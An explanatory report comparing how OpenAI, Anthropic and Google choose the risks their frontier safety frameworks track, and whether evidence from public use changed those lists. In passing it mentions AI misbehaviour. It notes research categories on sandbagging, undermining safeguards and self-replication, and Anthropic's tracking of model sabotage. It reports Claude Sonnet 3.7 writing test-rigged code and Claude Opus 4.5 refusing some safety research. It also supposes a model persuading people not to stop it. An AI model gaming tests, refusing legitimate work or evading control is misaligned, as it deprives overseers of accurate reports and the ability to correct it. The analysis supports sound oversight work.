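# Whether evidence from real-world use has changed which risks frontier AI safety frameworks track

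## What safety frameworks track, and what would count as usage evidence changing them

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models names a few severe risks, sets the point at which each becomes serious, and describes the safeguards required at that point. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google is now on the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The documents differ considerably, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists parts that recur across developers, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy. Companies began writing frameworks voluntarily, and laws in California,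 New York and the European Union have since built on them (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

Forecasts shaped the early lists of risks. OpenAI says in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it published its first framework well before models approached the capabilities it described. Since then, the public has used released models on an enormous scale, and developers have observed how. Companies plainly learn from this use, but whether it has changed the lists is a narrower question, and answering it requires some definitions.

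### What a listing does

A risk category is a kind of harm, or a dangerous capability, that a framework commits the developer to assess. Each category has a threat model, which is a specific account of how an AI model could lead to the harm, including who would act and what steps would be involved. A threshold is the level of capability, or sometimes of use, at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards.

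OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of its main categories. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when, connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group makes a recommendation, and top management decides. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

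In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model, and was therefore pausing internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Between those dates, OpenAI also described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to deploy. That pause is a less clear example of a threshold interrupting work, because OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a separate security incident as part of the background.

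Google also reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant "critical capability level" (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A safety case is a detailed argument that the company has brought the risk down to a manageable level.

Anthropic's list has had less power to stop a model since February 2026, when a rewrite separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. It must still publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers each listed threat model and assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. It promises to delay a model only in certain competitive situations, for instance when it has a clear lead and its model has crossed the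 threshold for automated research.

Companies use other policies to handle risks that their safety frameworks don't track. OpenAI handles persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), bans on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Such policies can be strict, and a company can always choose to hold a model back. But the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for persuasion, so it doesn't require OpenAI to establish that a model falls below one before launch.

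The threshold for getting on the list is also high. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so a harm can be common, serious and well documented and still fall below the threshold.

### The current lists

The table compares version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025), version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework (July 2026). OpenAI measures its "tracked" categories at each release that the framework covers, while its "research" categories are areas it is still studying. Google instead uses "tracked" for a set of capability levels it added in 2026. These cover significant harms at a lower level of capability than its critical levels do, and get proportionately lighter treatment.

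| Area of risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds: non-novel and novel weapons | Critical and tracked levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | No threshold | Same levels as chemical and biological |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | No threshold of its own | Critical level |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Tracked, as "AI self-improvement" | Threshold for automated research in key fields | Two critical levels |
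| Models acting against human control | Research: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (underperforming in tests), self-replication, undermining safeguards | Threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Outside the framework | No threshold | Critical level, "exploratory" |

All three developers list chemical and biological weapons and the automation of AI research. They differ on cyberattack, for which Anthropic has no separate threshold, and on manipulation, for which only Google has one.

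OpenAI's column is due to change. The company told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that in late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training runs.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second list of risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document meant to show how its practices line up with new legal requirements. The list includes harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not track, along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and warns that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. If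 a company adopts a category because a regulator asks for it, the change does not show that the company learned anything from its users.

### What counts as usage evidence

Usage evidence is what a developer learns from people's real use of a released model. Some of it comes from analysing conversations in bulk. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, uses a model to summarise individual conversations, groups similar summaries, and shows analysts the groups with private details removed. This can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show what people did after the conversation.

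In a misuse investigation, a developer's staff look into accounts that seem to be breaking the rules, try to work out who is behind them and what the model contributed, and can then cut off access. OpenAI uses such investigations to detect and disrupt influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. Investigations give far more detail than a bulk analysis, but only on the cases the developer noticed.

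User reports are complaints, flagged answers and support messages from users or people close to them. They can reveal harms that no automated filter was built to detect. The people who submit them are not a representative sample of users, so the reports are weak evidence of how common a harm is.

Incidents are events in which the use of a released model contributed to harm or nearly did. The developer may hear of one only after the police, a journalist or a victim's family. An incident is good evidence that a model can contribute to harm in a particular way, but we can infer little from it about how often this happens.

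Pre-release tests fall outside the definition, however realistic they are, because the tester sets the task. Academic experiments in which researchers recruit people and give them something to do with a chatbot are excluded for the same reason. Internal use by a developer's own staff and automated systems is real work, but it takes place inside the company, often before the public has the model.

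A single event can have features of both testing and real-world use. The background to OpenAI's August pause was a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Whatever OpenAI learned from the breach is evidence from testing, because the model responsible was unreleased, even though the breach did real damage to an outside company. If the rewritten framework adds a category because of the breach, that would show a developer revising its list in response to a real event, but not in response to public use.

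Anthropic and Google both include use in a threshold, but this wording can mislead because the use that matters for now is internal. Anthropic heads its list "Capability or usage threshold", and its entry on misaligned systems depends partly on how heavily people rely on a model, but it expects that entry to apply first to systems used extensively within major AI companies. One of Google's critical levels applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with AI progress running substantially faster than its historical rate, and Google says it may judge this from information about its own progress.

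### Telling whether usage evidence changed a framework

If a developer revises its framework after obtaining usage evidence, we need to determine what changed and how strong the link is between the evidence and the change.

The developer may have changed its list of risk categories, kept the list but changed a category's definition or threshold, changed only its tests and safeguards and not the framework, or changed nothing. The developer may state outright that evidence from real-world use led to a change, the timing and content of the revision may suggest it, or the link may be only conceivable.

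Misuse can fall within a tracked category without showing that the model is near that category's threshold. In a hypothetical case, a developer lists cyberattack as a category and sets the threshold at models that can break into well-defended systems without human guidance. Five months after releasing a model, the developer's investigators find that three small groups have used it to get into the control systems of rural water plants. The plants had weak defences and people guided every step, so nothing in the case shows that the model is near the threshold.

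The developer might respond by adding a category for attacks on physical infrastructure, which would change the list of tracked risks. Or it might keep the cyberattack category and lower the threshold to cover any model that lets unskilled people breach poorly defended utilities. That would change a definition, and it could matter more than a new category, since the developer's next model may already be over the new threshold. The developer could also leave the framework unchanged, but add a simulated water plant to its tests and train a filter to block requests about that type of control equipment. Or it might just ban the accounts and publish a short description of the case.

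Changing tests and safeguards is the routine response, and it could well stop the next attack sooner than revising the framework would. In safeguard plans dating from October 2024, Anthropic (2026) describes regularly updating its misuse filters with data from monitoring and incident response, none of which requires a new risk category. Counting every such update as a framework change would make usage evidence seem to change frameworks constantly, while ignoring these updates would wrongly suggest that developers learn nothing from use.

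Suppose the invented developer lowers its threshold. If its revision note says that the water-plant cases prompted the change, the developer has stated the link. If the note gives no reason, but the revision comes out ten weeks after the investigation and the new wording mentions poorly defended utilities, the timing and content suggest a link. If the revision comes out eighteen months later, with infrastructure as one item among a dozen, and a government has warned about water systems in the meantime, a link is only conceivable. Even in the ten-week case the link is uncertain, because a misuse investigation, a rival's new framework and a surprising test result can all favor the same change in the same quarter, and the people who drafted the revision may disagree about which of them was decisive.

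Most of the public evidence on such links comes from the change logs that developers attach to their frameworks, and these have gaps. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the appendix listing OpenAI's changes is incomplete and that readers should not rely on it. In its May 2026 entry, Anthropic says it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", but it does not say what showed that the old wording was inadequate. Developers also have decent reasons to keep misuse evidence private. Anthropic lists public safety and personal privacy among its grounds for redacting Risk Reports, and both would apply to an investigation of someone trying to make a poison.

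A log that doesn't mention usage is therefore only weak evidence that usage played no part, and how weak depends on how detailed the log is. Anthropic explained at some length in its July 2026 entry that it rewrote its threshold for automated research because discussion had raised an awkward case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research while the overall pace of progress stays level or slows. If usage evidence had driven that change, the entry was an obvious place to mention it, so its absence there is stronger evidence than its absence from a one-line note would be.

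## The rules for admitting a risk, and where they let usage evidence in

OpenAI and Anthropic have published admission criteria, the tests a risk must pass to get its own category. Google describes a procedure for identifying risks but publishes no such tests. None of the three companies rules out usage evidence, and none requires a harm to have happened before listing it. But a harm observed in use has to meet the same standard as a hypothetical one, and most observed harms are too small or too gradual to meet it.

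### The tests

In April 2025, OpenAI said it would track a capability if the resulting risk met five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's safety framework:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** it can build or adopt tests of a model's capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** there is a plausible threat model that ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
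- **Net new:** without frontier AI, people could not bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that type of attacker. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the point of comparison.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is bound to follow because nobody has a feasible remedy.

Two of these are easy to misread. "Measurable" refers to tests of a model. Even excellent statistics on a harm in the world would not be enough if nobody could write a test that predicts which models will cause it. A harm that people have already caused with a chatbot can still be "net new" if they could not have caused it as cheaply or as widely without one.

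If a capability doesn't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, OpenAI can make it a Research Category. OpenAI then works on threat models and measurement for it, and its Safety Advisory Group periodically considers whether the findings justify changing the framework. This gives some risks a second way onto the tracked list, but it excludes moderate harms, because a Research Category also requires the potential for severe harm.

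Anthropic's criteria work more like a ranking. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company says it favours threat models that combine high potential damage with high likelihood, and in which AI clearly adds to the risk from other technologies and background conditions. It gives lower priority to attacks that have historically been rare or not very damaging, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change that pattern. It gives extra weight to threats that offer little early warning, because prevention matters more when there is less time to respond, and to threats that would give it useful practice for dealing with others.

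The criterion on damage and likelihood is close to what economists call expected damage, which is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. Anthropic sometimes estimates this roughly and sometimes reasons about it informally. It gives no cutoff, so an outsider can't calculate whether a risk should have made the list. Its idea of catastrophe is also more extreme than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Its examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

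Google identifies risks that could stem from its models, then analyses which could be significant or severe. It considers what its models can do, how they tend to behave and what they have access to, and it draws on sources "such as" internal lists of risks, staff expertise and outside research. Usage data isn't named among these sources, but the words "such as" don't rule it out. For a severe risk, Google works out the main foreseeable paths to harm and sets a critical capability level at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one of them. A researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research group, wrote in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) that the company could better justify its chosen levels.

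### Openings for usage evidence

OpenAI's broadest provision for admitting usage evidence is its promise to review its list of tracked risks periodically "or when we learn significant new information". OpenAI doesn't define "significant", and a new pattern of misuse could presumably qualify. The company also says that its risk assessments draw on internal "signals", which could include reports from its misuse investigators.

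In the same document's fourth footnote, OpenAI calls past deployment experience an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that net-new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. The footnote belongs to a passage on threat models for categories OpenAI already tracks, so it supports using deployment experience to refine a category but leaves open whether such experience could lead OpenAI to add one.

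OpenAI is much more specific about how usage evidence can help once a risk category is on its list. To judge its safeguards, it suggests counting the jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) found through monitoring and user reports in past deployments, checking how well its human monitoring teams have performed, and searching records of past use for signs that a model's values have gone wrong. It treats its own capability tests as a lower bound on what people may get a model to do in real use. These steps could make OpenAI much better at managing biological or cyber risk without adding a category to its list.

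The same is true of Google, which says that monitoring models after release may lead it to update its risk assessments, safety cases and safeguards. If past incidents suggest that many people will attempt a certain kind of misuse, Google may require stronger safeguards against it. But it describes this monitoring in terms of incidents related to its existing risk domains, so it is unclear how it would handle other kinds of incident. Google says it reviews the list of domains itself using its record of following the framework, high-quality research, information from industry forums and the results of its evaluations. An unfamiliar incident might be most likely to influence that review if a researcher wrote a paper about it. Google does say that lessons from monitoring help improve its "policies", which could include the framework, but it doesn't say so explicitly.

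At Anthropic, the historical check is the most promising way for usage evidence to affect which risks are tracked. If a type of attack had occurred about five times a year for decades, and misuse investigators then found forty cases in one year, most of them involving a chatbot, that would be a specific reason to think AI had changed the pattern. Anthropic's criteria would then allow the threat a higher priority. But a record of few incidents in use also becomes part of the history, and may keep a threat low on the list even if it is of a kind that would give no warning. Anthropic partly corrects for this by giving such threats extra weight.

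### The search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI once had a process for using evidence of real-world misuse to find new risk categories. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) wrote that its list of categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive". It had tried to choose the smallest set of "tripwires" that would cover any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine, and it promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", or kinds of catastrophic risk it had not yet identified. To help find them, it planned to follow new research and monitor observed misuse.

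The Preparedness team, which did the day-to-day work on the framework, was responsible for the search. If it found a new kind of risk, it had to make the case for a new category. It also had to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, company leaders and the board. A proposal to change the framework had to include suggested wording and a summary of the evidence for and against. For about sixteen months, a misuse investigator at OpenAI with a surprising finding therefore had an obvious team to take it to, and the finding could appear in that team's monthly report.

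OpenAI does not mention unknown unknowns in version 2 of the framework. In the change log, it doesn't record the removal of the process or credit the process with any of the categories in the new version. OpenAI may still be doing the same work without describing it, since it continues to investigate misuse and has promised to review the framework at least once a year. But it no longer publicly commits to looking for risks missing from the list.

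When version 2 came out, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI's new method was to revise the framework once unknown risks became known, whereas the old approach had treated them as a threat without having to identify them first. He is right about the wording, but the old process was weaker than his description suggests. OpenAI had set no threshold and required no safeguards for unknown unknowns, so until somebody identified the risk, the process gave it no particular grounds for delaying a model. The change was still a loss, because a company that stops looking for new risks will tend to learn about them later.

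### Who can propose a change, and who decides

Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, the Preparedness team or any other team could propose a change. The Safety Advisory Group assessed the proposal, the chief executive or a delegate decided, and the board could overrule the decision. OpenAI kept most of this process in version 2. The advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, leadership decides with or without the group's participation, and the board can still reverse the decision. Severe risks that develop quickly have a fast track. However, OpenAI no longer says whose job it is to make the case for a new category.

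In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team, which used to have that job, and divided its work among senior staff on existing teams. OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). A spokesperson said that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. These are the three areas on the tracked list. The spokesperson didn't mention anyone whose main job is to look beyond the list, though Jain may well be responsible for everything else, and a short press statement is a poor guide to how a company works.

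Under Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, proposed changes to it. The board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic published its criteria for threat models in an appendix in 2026, but did not say there who applies them or how an employee who studies misuse could propose a new threat model.

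Google says only that "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" will review an updated framework. A GovAI researcher complained in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google does not explain who is responsible for which decisions, who can block a release, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### A common harm and a rare warning

To see how the criteria work, suppose criminals use a chatbot to pose as landlords and collect deposits on apartments they don't own. With help from several banks, the developer's investigators link the chatbot to 60,000 cases in a year, with an average loss of $1,500. The evidence is excellent, and the losses total $90 million.

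This harm is not severe enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. "Hundreds of billions" reasonably means at least $200 billion, which is more than 2,000 times the annual losses. The scam may also fail the "net new" test because fake landlords existed long before chatbots, although a large enough fall in the cost of running the scam might qualify it. The harm is measurable, since a developer could easily test how well a model writes fake listings and answers questions from prospective tenants.

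Severity won't always exclude a common harm, however. If a model has a billion users and leaves one in 500,000 gravely injured, that is 2,000 people. OpenAI doesn't say that the injuries have to come from a single event or occur within a certain period, so this harm could arguably count as severe. It would then have to meet the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. The first fifty injuries would give the developer a chance to fix the model before most of the others occurred, so the severe total would be neither immediate nor inevitable. Gradual harm is easy to document because cases keep appearing, but those cases also give the developer a chance to intervene, which under OpenAI's rules is a reason not to track the harm. This assumes that the developer notices the early cases and acts on them.

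The rental scam also does badly under Anthropic's criteria. It is almost certain to happen, but the damage is modest. An imaginary cyberattack with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage would have an expected damage of $1 billion a year, about eleven times the damage from the scam. The scam gets no extra weight for historical precedent, because rental fraud has never been catastrophic, or for being hard to detect, because victims complain within days. Anthropic would probably deal with it through its work on safeguards and misuse, which also covers child safety, self-harm, the encouragement of users' delusions and, despite the obvious potential for damage, the use of its models in cyberattacks.

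A rare precursor of a catastrophe is harder to classify. Suppose that several hundred power producers sell electricity through AI agents built on the same model. The agents all misread a weather notice in the same way and withdraw their offers within a minute. The grid operator covers the gap with spare capacity, so nobody loses power, and reports the incident to the developer. During a deep freeze, with less capacity to spare, the same mistake might cause a blackout that kills thousands.

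This risk passes several of OpenAI's tests. The incident helps to establish a plausible path to harm, and the threat model is severe even though nobody has been hurt. The harm from a blackout would be immediate. Whether the risk is net new is debatable. Blackouts are old, but in 2021 it would have been hard for hundreds of separate companies to make the same mistake at the same moment.

The biggest obstacle is measurability. The danger comes from many copies of a model sharing a flaw, which a more capable model might be less likely to have, so there is no obvious capability test on which a higher score would mean more danger. The best realistic outcome is probably a Research Category, which would lead to more study but would not set a threshold that the next model has to stay below.

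The incident might have a better chance of getting the risk admitted under Anthropic's more flexible criteria. The potential damage is great and AI's role is clear. One near miss is weak evidence of likelihood, and the historical rarity of very deadly blackouts would normally lower the risk's priority. But the incident is a specific reason to think AI could change that pattern, so usage evidence could decide whether the risk is admitted.

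Anthropic already tracks sabotage by its own models, largely because it could make other catastrophes more likely. One example the company gives of this effect is a rise of at least 50 percent in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Anthropic didn't need an actual case to list this threat. As of February 2026, its automated monitors and employees had found nothing in internal use that would significantly contribute to the kinds of sabotage it describes.

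The power-market report might never reach the criteria. Anthropic says its staff are less likely to investigate model failures that are rare and have "no clear path to catastrophe". That is a sensible way to allocate staff time, but here the path becomes clear only after someone investigates the incident, talks to the grid operator and asks what would have happened in worse weather. Without that work, the company has no threat model to rank.

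### Whether usage evidence should shape the list

Developers defend short lists mainly by arguing that attention is scarce. Anthropic argues that concentrating on a few risks produces robust safeguards, which often partly carry over to other risks, while analysing many more would spread its staff too thin. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that deserve the most rigorous treatment. A longer list does add work, because every category OpenAI tracks needs a threat model, tests for each covered release and a plan for safeguards. A fourth category would compete with the first three for the same specialists.

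The developers also argue that nobody can wait for data on catastrophes. OpenAI's experience with cyberattacks supports this. OpenAI listed the category in its first framework, when it described its thresholds as speculative, so it already had a cyber threshold to apply when it assessed Astra. A company that waited for a released model to cause a severe attack would have to write the threshold and the rules for responding to it during an emergency.

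Anthropic also reports that the non-catastrophic problems it saw after release, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 writing code rigged to pass particular tests, had generally shown up in earlier testing. The closest thing to a counterexample it knew of was Claude Opus 4.5's occasional refusal to help with certain safety research, which the UK's AI Security Institute found before the public release. This evidence is a good reason to trust pre-release tests of how a model behaves, and Anthropic uses it to argue that its models don't act very differently once deployed. It is much weaker evidence of what criminals will do with a model, or what happens when hundreds of companies rely on the same one.

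Mowshowitz criticizes OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts that there is a good reason to leave out a harm if people can deal with it after it starts, but he worries that some harms weaken people's ability or willingness to respond. He was writing about persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its list in the same revision, and he argued that a sufficiently persuasive model might convince people not to stop it. More generally, he thinks it is hopeless to defend only against dangers that one can describe in detail, and that developers should track risks long before they become problems.

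Mowshowitz's objection to the criteria is strong, but it doesn't support relying on usage evidence, because he wants OpenAI to track more risks earlier, including some that have left no trace in use. He and the developers agree that waiting for harm is a bad way to discover a catastrophic risk, but they disagree about how much to track in the meantime. In 2023, OpenAI itself made the most direct case for learning about new risk categories from use, saying that monitoring misuse would help it find threats it had overlooked.

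A lower tier of risks might satisfy some critics without diluting the main list. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI researcher welcomed Google's "tracked" levels because they let the company start managing a risk before it becomes severe, and urged other developers to consider something similar. Serious harms seen in use might fit in such a tier. So far, Google has created these levels only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for models that could undermine human control. The researcher also noted that Google hasn't explained where "significant" harm ends and "severe" harm begins.

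Developers can reply that they handle unlisted risks through other policies. Anthropic, for example, describes research programmes outside its framework that deal largely with things people already do with its models. This answers the charge of neglect fairly well, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a company can more easily change its mind about a risk when it hasn't published a threshold for it.

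OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach gives some idea of how well a company can revise its framework as problems become known. The breach came from testing, not public use, but it exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's precautions. Within weeks, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its most capable models used tools, and said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. Axios noted that most of that framework dated back to 2023. OpenAI acted quickly once it knew about the problem, but only after another company had been breached.

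Catastrophes can't wait for data, which is a good reason not to *require* usage evidence before listing a risk. Companies can still search usage for risks that nobody has listed, and in 2023 OpenAI planned both to do this and to list risks without waiting for such evidence. Searching needn't make the list much longer, because each candidate would still have to meet the criteria for admission. Relaxing those criteria would create a much larger burden. If OpenAI dropped the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, for example, it might have to track a number of gradual harms and test for them before each covered release, and the results could hold up a launch. Whether that would be worth the burden depends largely on how reliably companies act on early cases when no framework obliges them to.

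## OpenAI's category changes and the removal of persuasion

OpenAI has revised its list of tracked risks once, in April 2025. It removed persuasion, moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a research list, and split up a category for autonomous models. Its stated reasons don't mention how people had used its released models. Even so, before it removed persuasion, OpenAI had been watching people use its models for propaganda and had repeatedly found that few real people paid attention to it.

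### Four categories become three

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI planned to score models low, medium, high or critical in each category. It could release a model only if every score was medium or lower after safeguards, and could keep developing one only if every score was high or lower.

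In version 2, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The table lists the category changes and one threshold change that turned out to matter.

| Change in April 2025 | What it altered | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion removed | List | Doesn't fit the definition of severe harm or the criteria for inclusion |
| Nuclear and radiological threats moved to research | List | Key knowledge is classified, and the physical barriers are high |
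| AI self-improvement separated from model autonomy | List | A distinct and potentially irremediable risk that needs its own tests |
| Long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to research | List | Threat models not yet mature |
| Sandbagging and undermining safeguards added as research areas | List | Only the general case for research categories: they need more study or could weaken safeguards |
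| Critical threshold for cybersecurity reworded | Definition | None |

OpenAI doesn't attribute any of these changes to usage evidence. For every row except persuasion, a link is at most conceivable.

OpenAI's argument about nuclear weapons is mostly that it can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting, because much of the expertise needed to build a working bomb is secret. It also points to practical obstacles, such as getting fissile material. It still builds safeguards against dangerous questions about weapons and tests how well its models refuse them. This reasoning doesn't depend on how many users had asked for help with a bomb, or how far they got.

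The old autonomy category covered several different abilities, including copying itself and surviving on outside computers, and doing AI research by itself. OpenAI made AI research a separate category because it could rapidly accelerate capabilities in a way that would be hard to track. This is a forecast about future models, since no model released by April 2025 could have given OpenAI an example of runaway self-improvement.

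Version 2 made one of the tests for Critical cybersecurity capability easier to meet, a change OpenAI never explained. In 2023, a model could reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects". In version 2, it only has to do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical in September 2026, it said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. That closely matches the newer wording, and Astra probably would not have met the older version of this test. The easier test may therefore have done more to restrict a model than any of the changes OpenAI explained.

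OpenAI's change log doesn't single out this edit, and it has other gaps. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained on X that the company had quietly dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned models, meaning models given extra training for a particular purpose. In 2023, OpenAI had promised to test versions fine-tuned for the kind of misuse in question. Version 2 of the framework gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate worry about the new thresholds, especially in cybersecurity, the only category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model.

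OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a later version of the framework. None of the nine posts on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 includes one. In August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework but didn't name any category it would add or drop.

### Persuasion as OpenAI first defined it

In 2023, OpenAI defined a model's persuasive ability as the level of human persuasion it could match at almost no cost. Strong persuasion, such as a long doorstep conversation or a polished podcast, usually takes a lot of human effort. A model that could match it would let anyone produce as much of it as they wanted.

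A model rated low was about as convincing as a low-quality article. A model rated medium matched ordinary human persuasion, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. OpenAI compared this to hiring a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce, which would be useful to both scammers and political campaigns.

A model rated "high" for persuasion would be as effective as a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI didn't explain exactly what that meant, but it said such a model could dramatically affect elections. A model rated "critical" could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. OpenAI called this a superhuman threat, and a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets.

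OpenAI also used the persuasion category in its first worked example of how its new rules would apply. In the example, the Preparedness team finds that a newly trained model has reached high risk for persuasion. OpenAI then holds back the model until safeguards bring the risk down to medium, and tightens security so that foreign disinformation groups can't steal it.

Usage evidence had a clearer role in the persuasion category than in any other. OpenAI published a sample scorecard with placeholder results, and its persuasion entry included a line on "monitored misuse". That line covered the share of users using the model for political persuasion and whether investigators had found election campaigns that relied on OpenAI's models. The sample entries for the other three named categories listed only tests.

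Several released models later scored medium. In its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI judged that the model's text had barely crossed the medium threshold. The text was no more persuasive than human writing overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. The models o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 also scored medium, as did deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. One of the later tests used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. OpenAI estimated that o1's arguments were more persuasive than roughly 80 to 90 percent of the human replies.

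Medium was the highest score at which OpenAI could release a model, so a score one level higher would have blocked the release of these models. The category had some practical effect even without a high score. In February 2025, OpenAI said it would keep the model behind deep research out of its API for developers while it reconsidered its approach to persuasion. It removed the category about two months later and offered deep research to developers that June. The timing suggests that the category's effect on releases may have contributed to its removal, but biological and chemical risk had also reached medium, and OpenAI kept that category.

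### What use had shown by then

OpenAI's users had surprised it on this subject before. In March 2022, the company published what it had learned from running GPT-3, an early language model, as a commercial service. It had designed its rules and detection systems around risks that researchers expected, such as misleading political content, but then caught hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Its examples included spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

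OpenAI changed its detection work in response, so real-world use did affect what the company looked for. But OpenAI did not conclude that propaganda was a minor risk. Its first framework, published 21 months after the 2022 account, linked to that account in the introduction and still made persuasion one of the four categories.

In 2024, OpenAI began publishing its investigations of influence operations. Its May report described five operations, from Russia, China, Iran and a company in Israel. The operators had used OpenAI's models to write posts, articles and comments, to translate text, and to fake engagement by replying to their own posts. OpenAI rated the operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for activity confined to one community on one platform, to six, for activity that provokes a policy response or a call for violence. None of the five scored above two, meaning they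 had posted on several platforms without attracting a real audience. OpenAI found no sign that its models had meaningfully increased the operations' reach.

The August report described an Iranian operation that wrote about the American presidential election, among other topics. Most of its social media posts received few or no likes, shares or comments. In October, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year, including some that used its models for cyber operations. It said it had seen no election-related operation that attracted viral engagement or built a lasting audience.

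OpenAI reported in February 2025 that a Chinese operation had used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles criticising the United States, and had placed them in mainstream news outlets in Latin America, some apparently as sponsored content. This was better placement than most earlier operations had achieved, but OpenAI had no evidence that the articles had changed any country's politics.

These reports are good evidence about the operations OpenAI caught, but weaker evidence about persuasion in general. A successful operation may be harder to find, and an operator using another company's model would not appear in OpenAI's accounts. The reports also measure attention, which is only the first step in changing someone's mind. If 40 people read a post and 30 of them change their vote, the post is very persuasive even though the operation has almost no reach.

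The operators also used the models in an old-fashioned way, to produce more of the posts and articles that propagandists had always produced. The posts went unread for the usual reason that hardly anyone follows a fake account. OpenAI's upper thresholds were about how convincing a model could be once it had someone's attention, and a failed spam campaign provides little evidence about that.

### Why OpenAI took persuasion off the list

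OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the framework deals with risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It added that many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, such as technical standards and state laws that help people trace where content came from.

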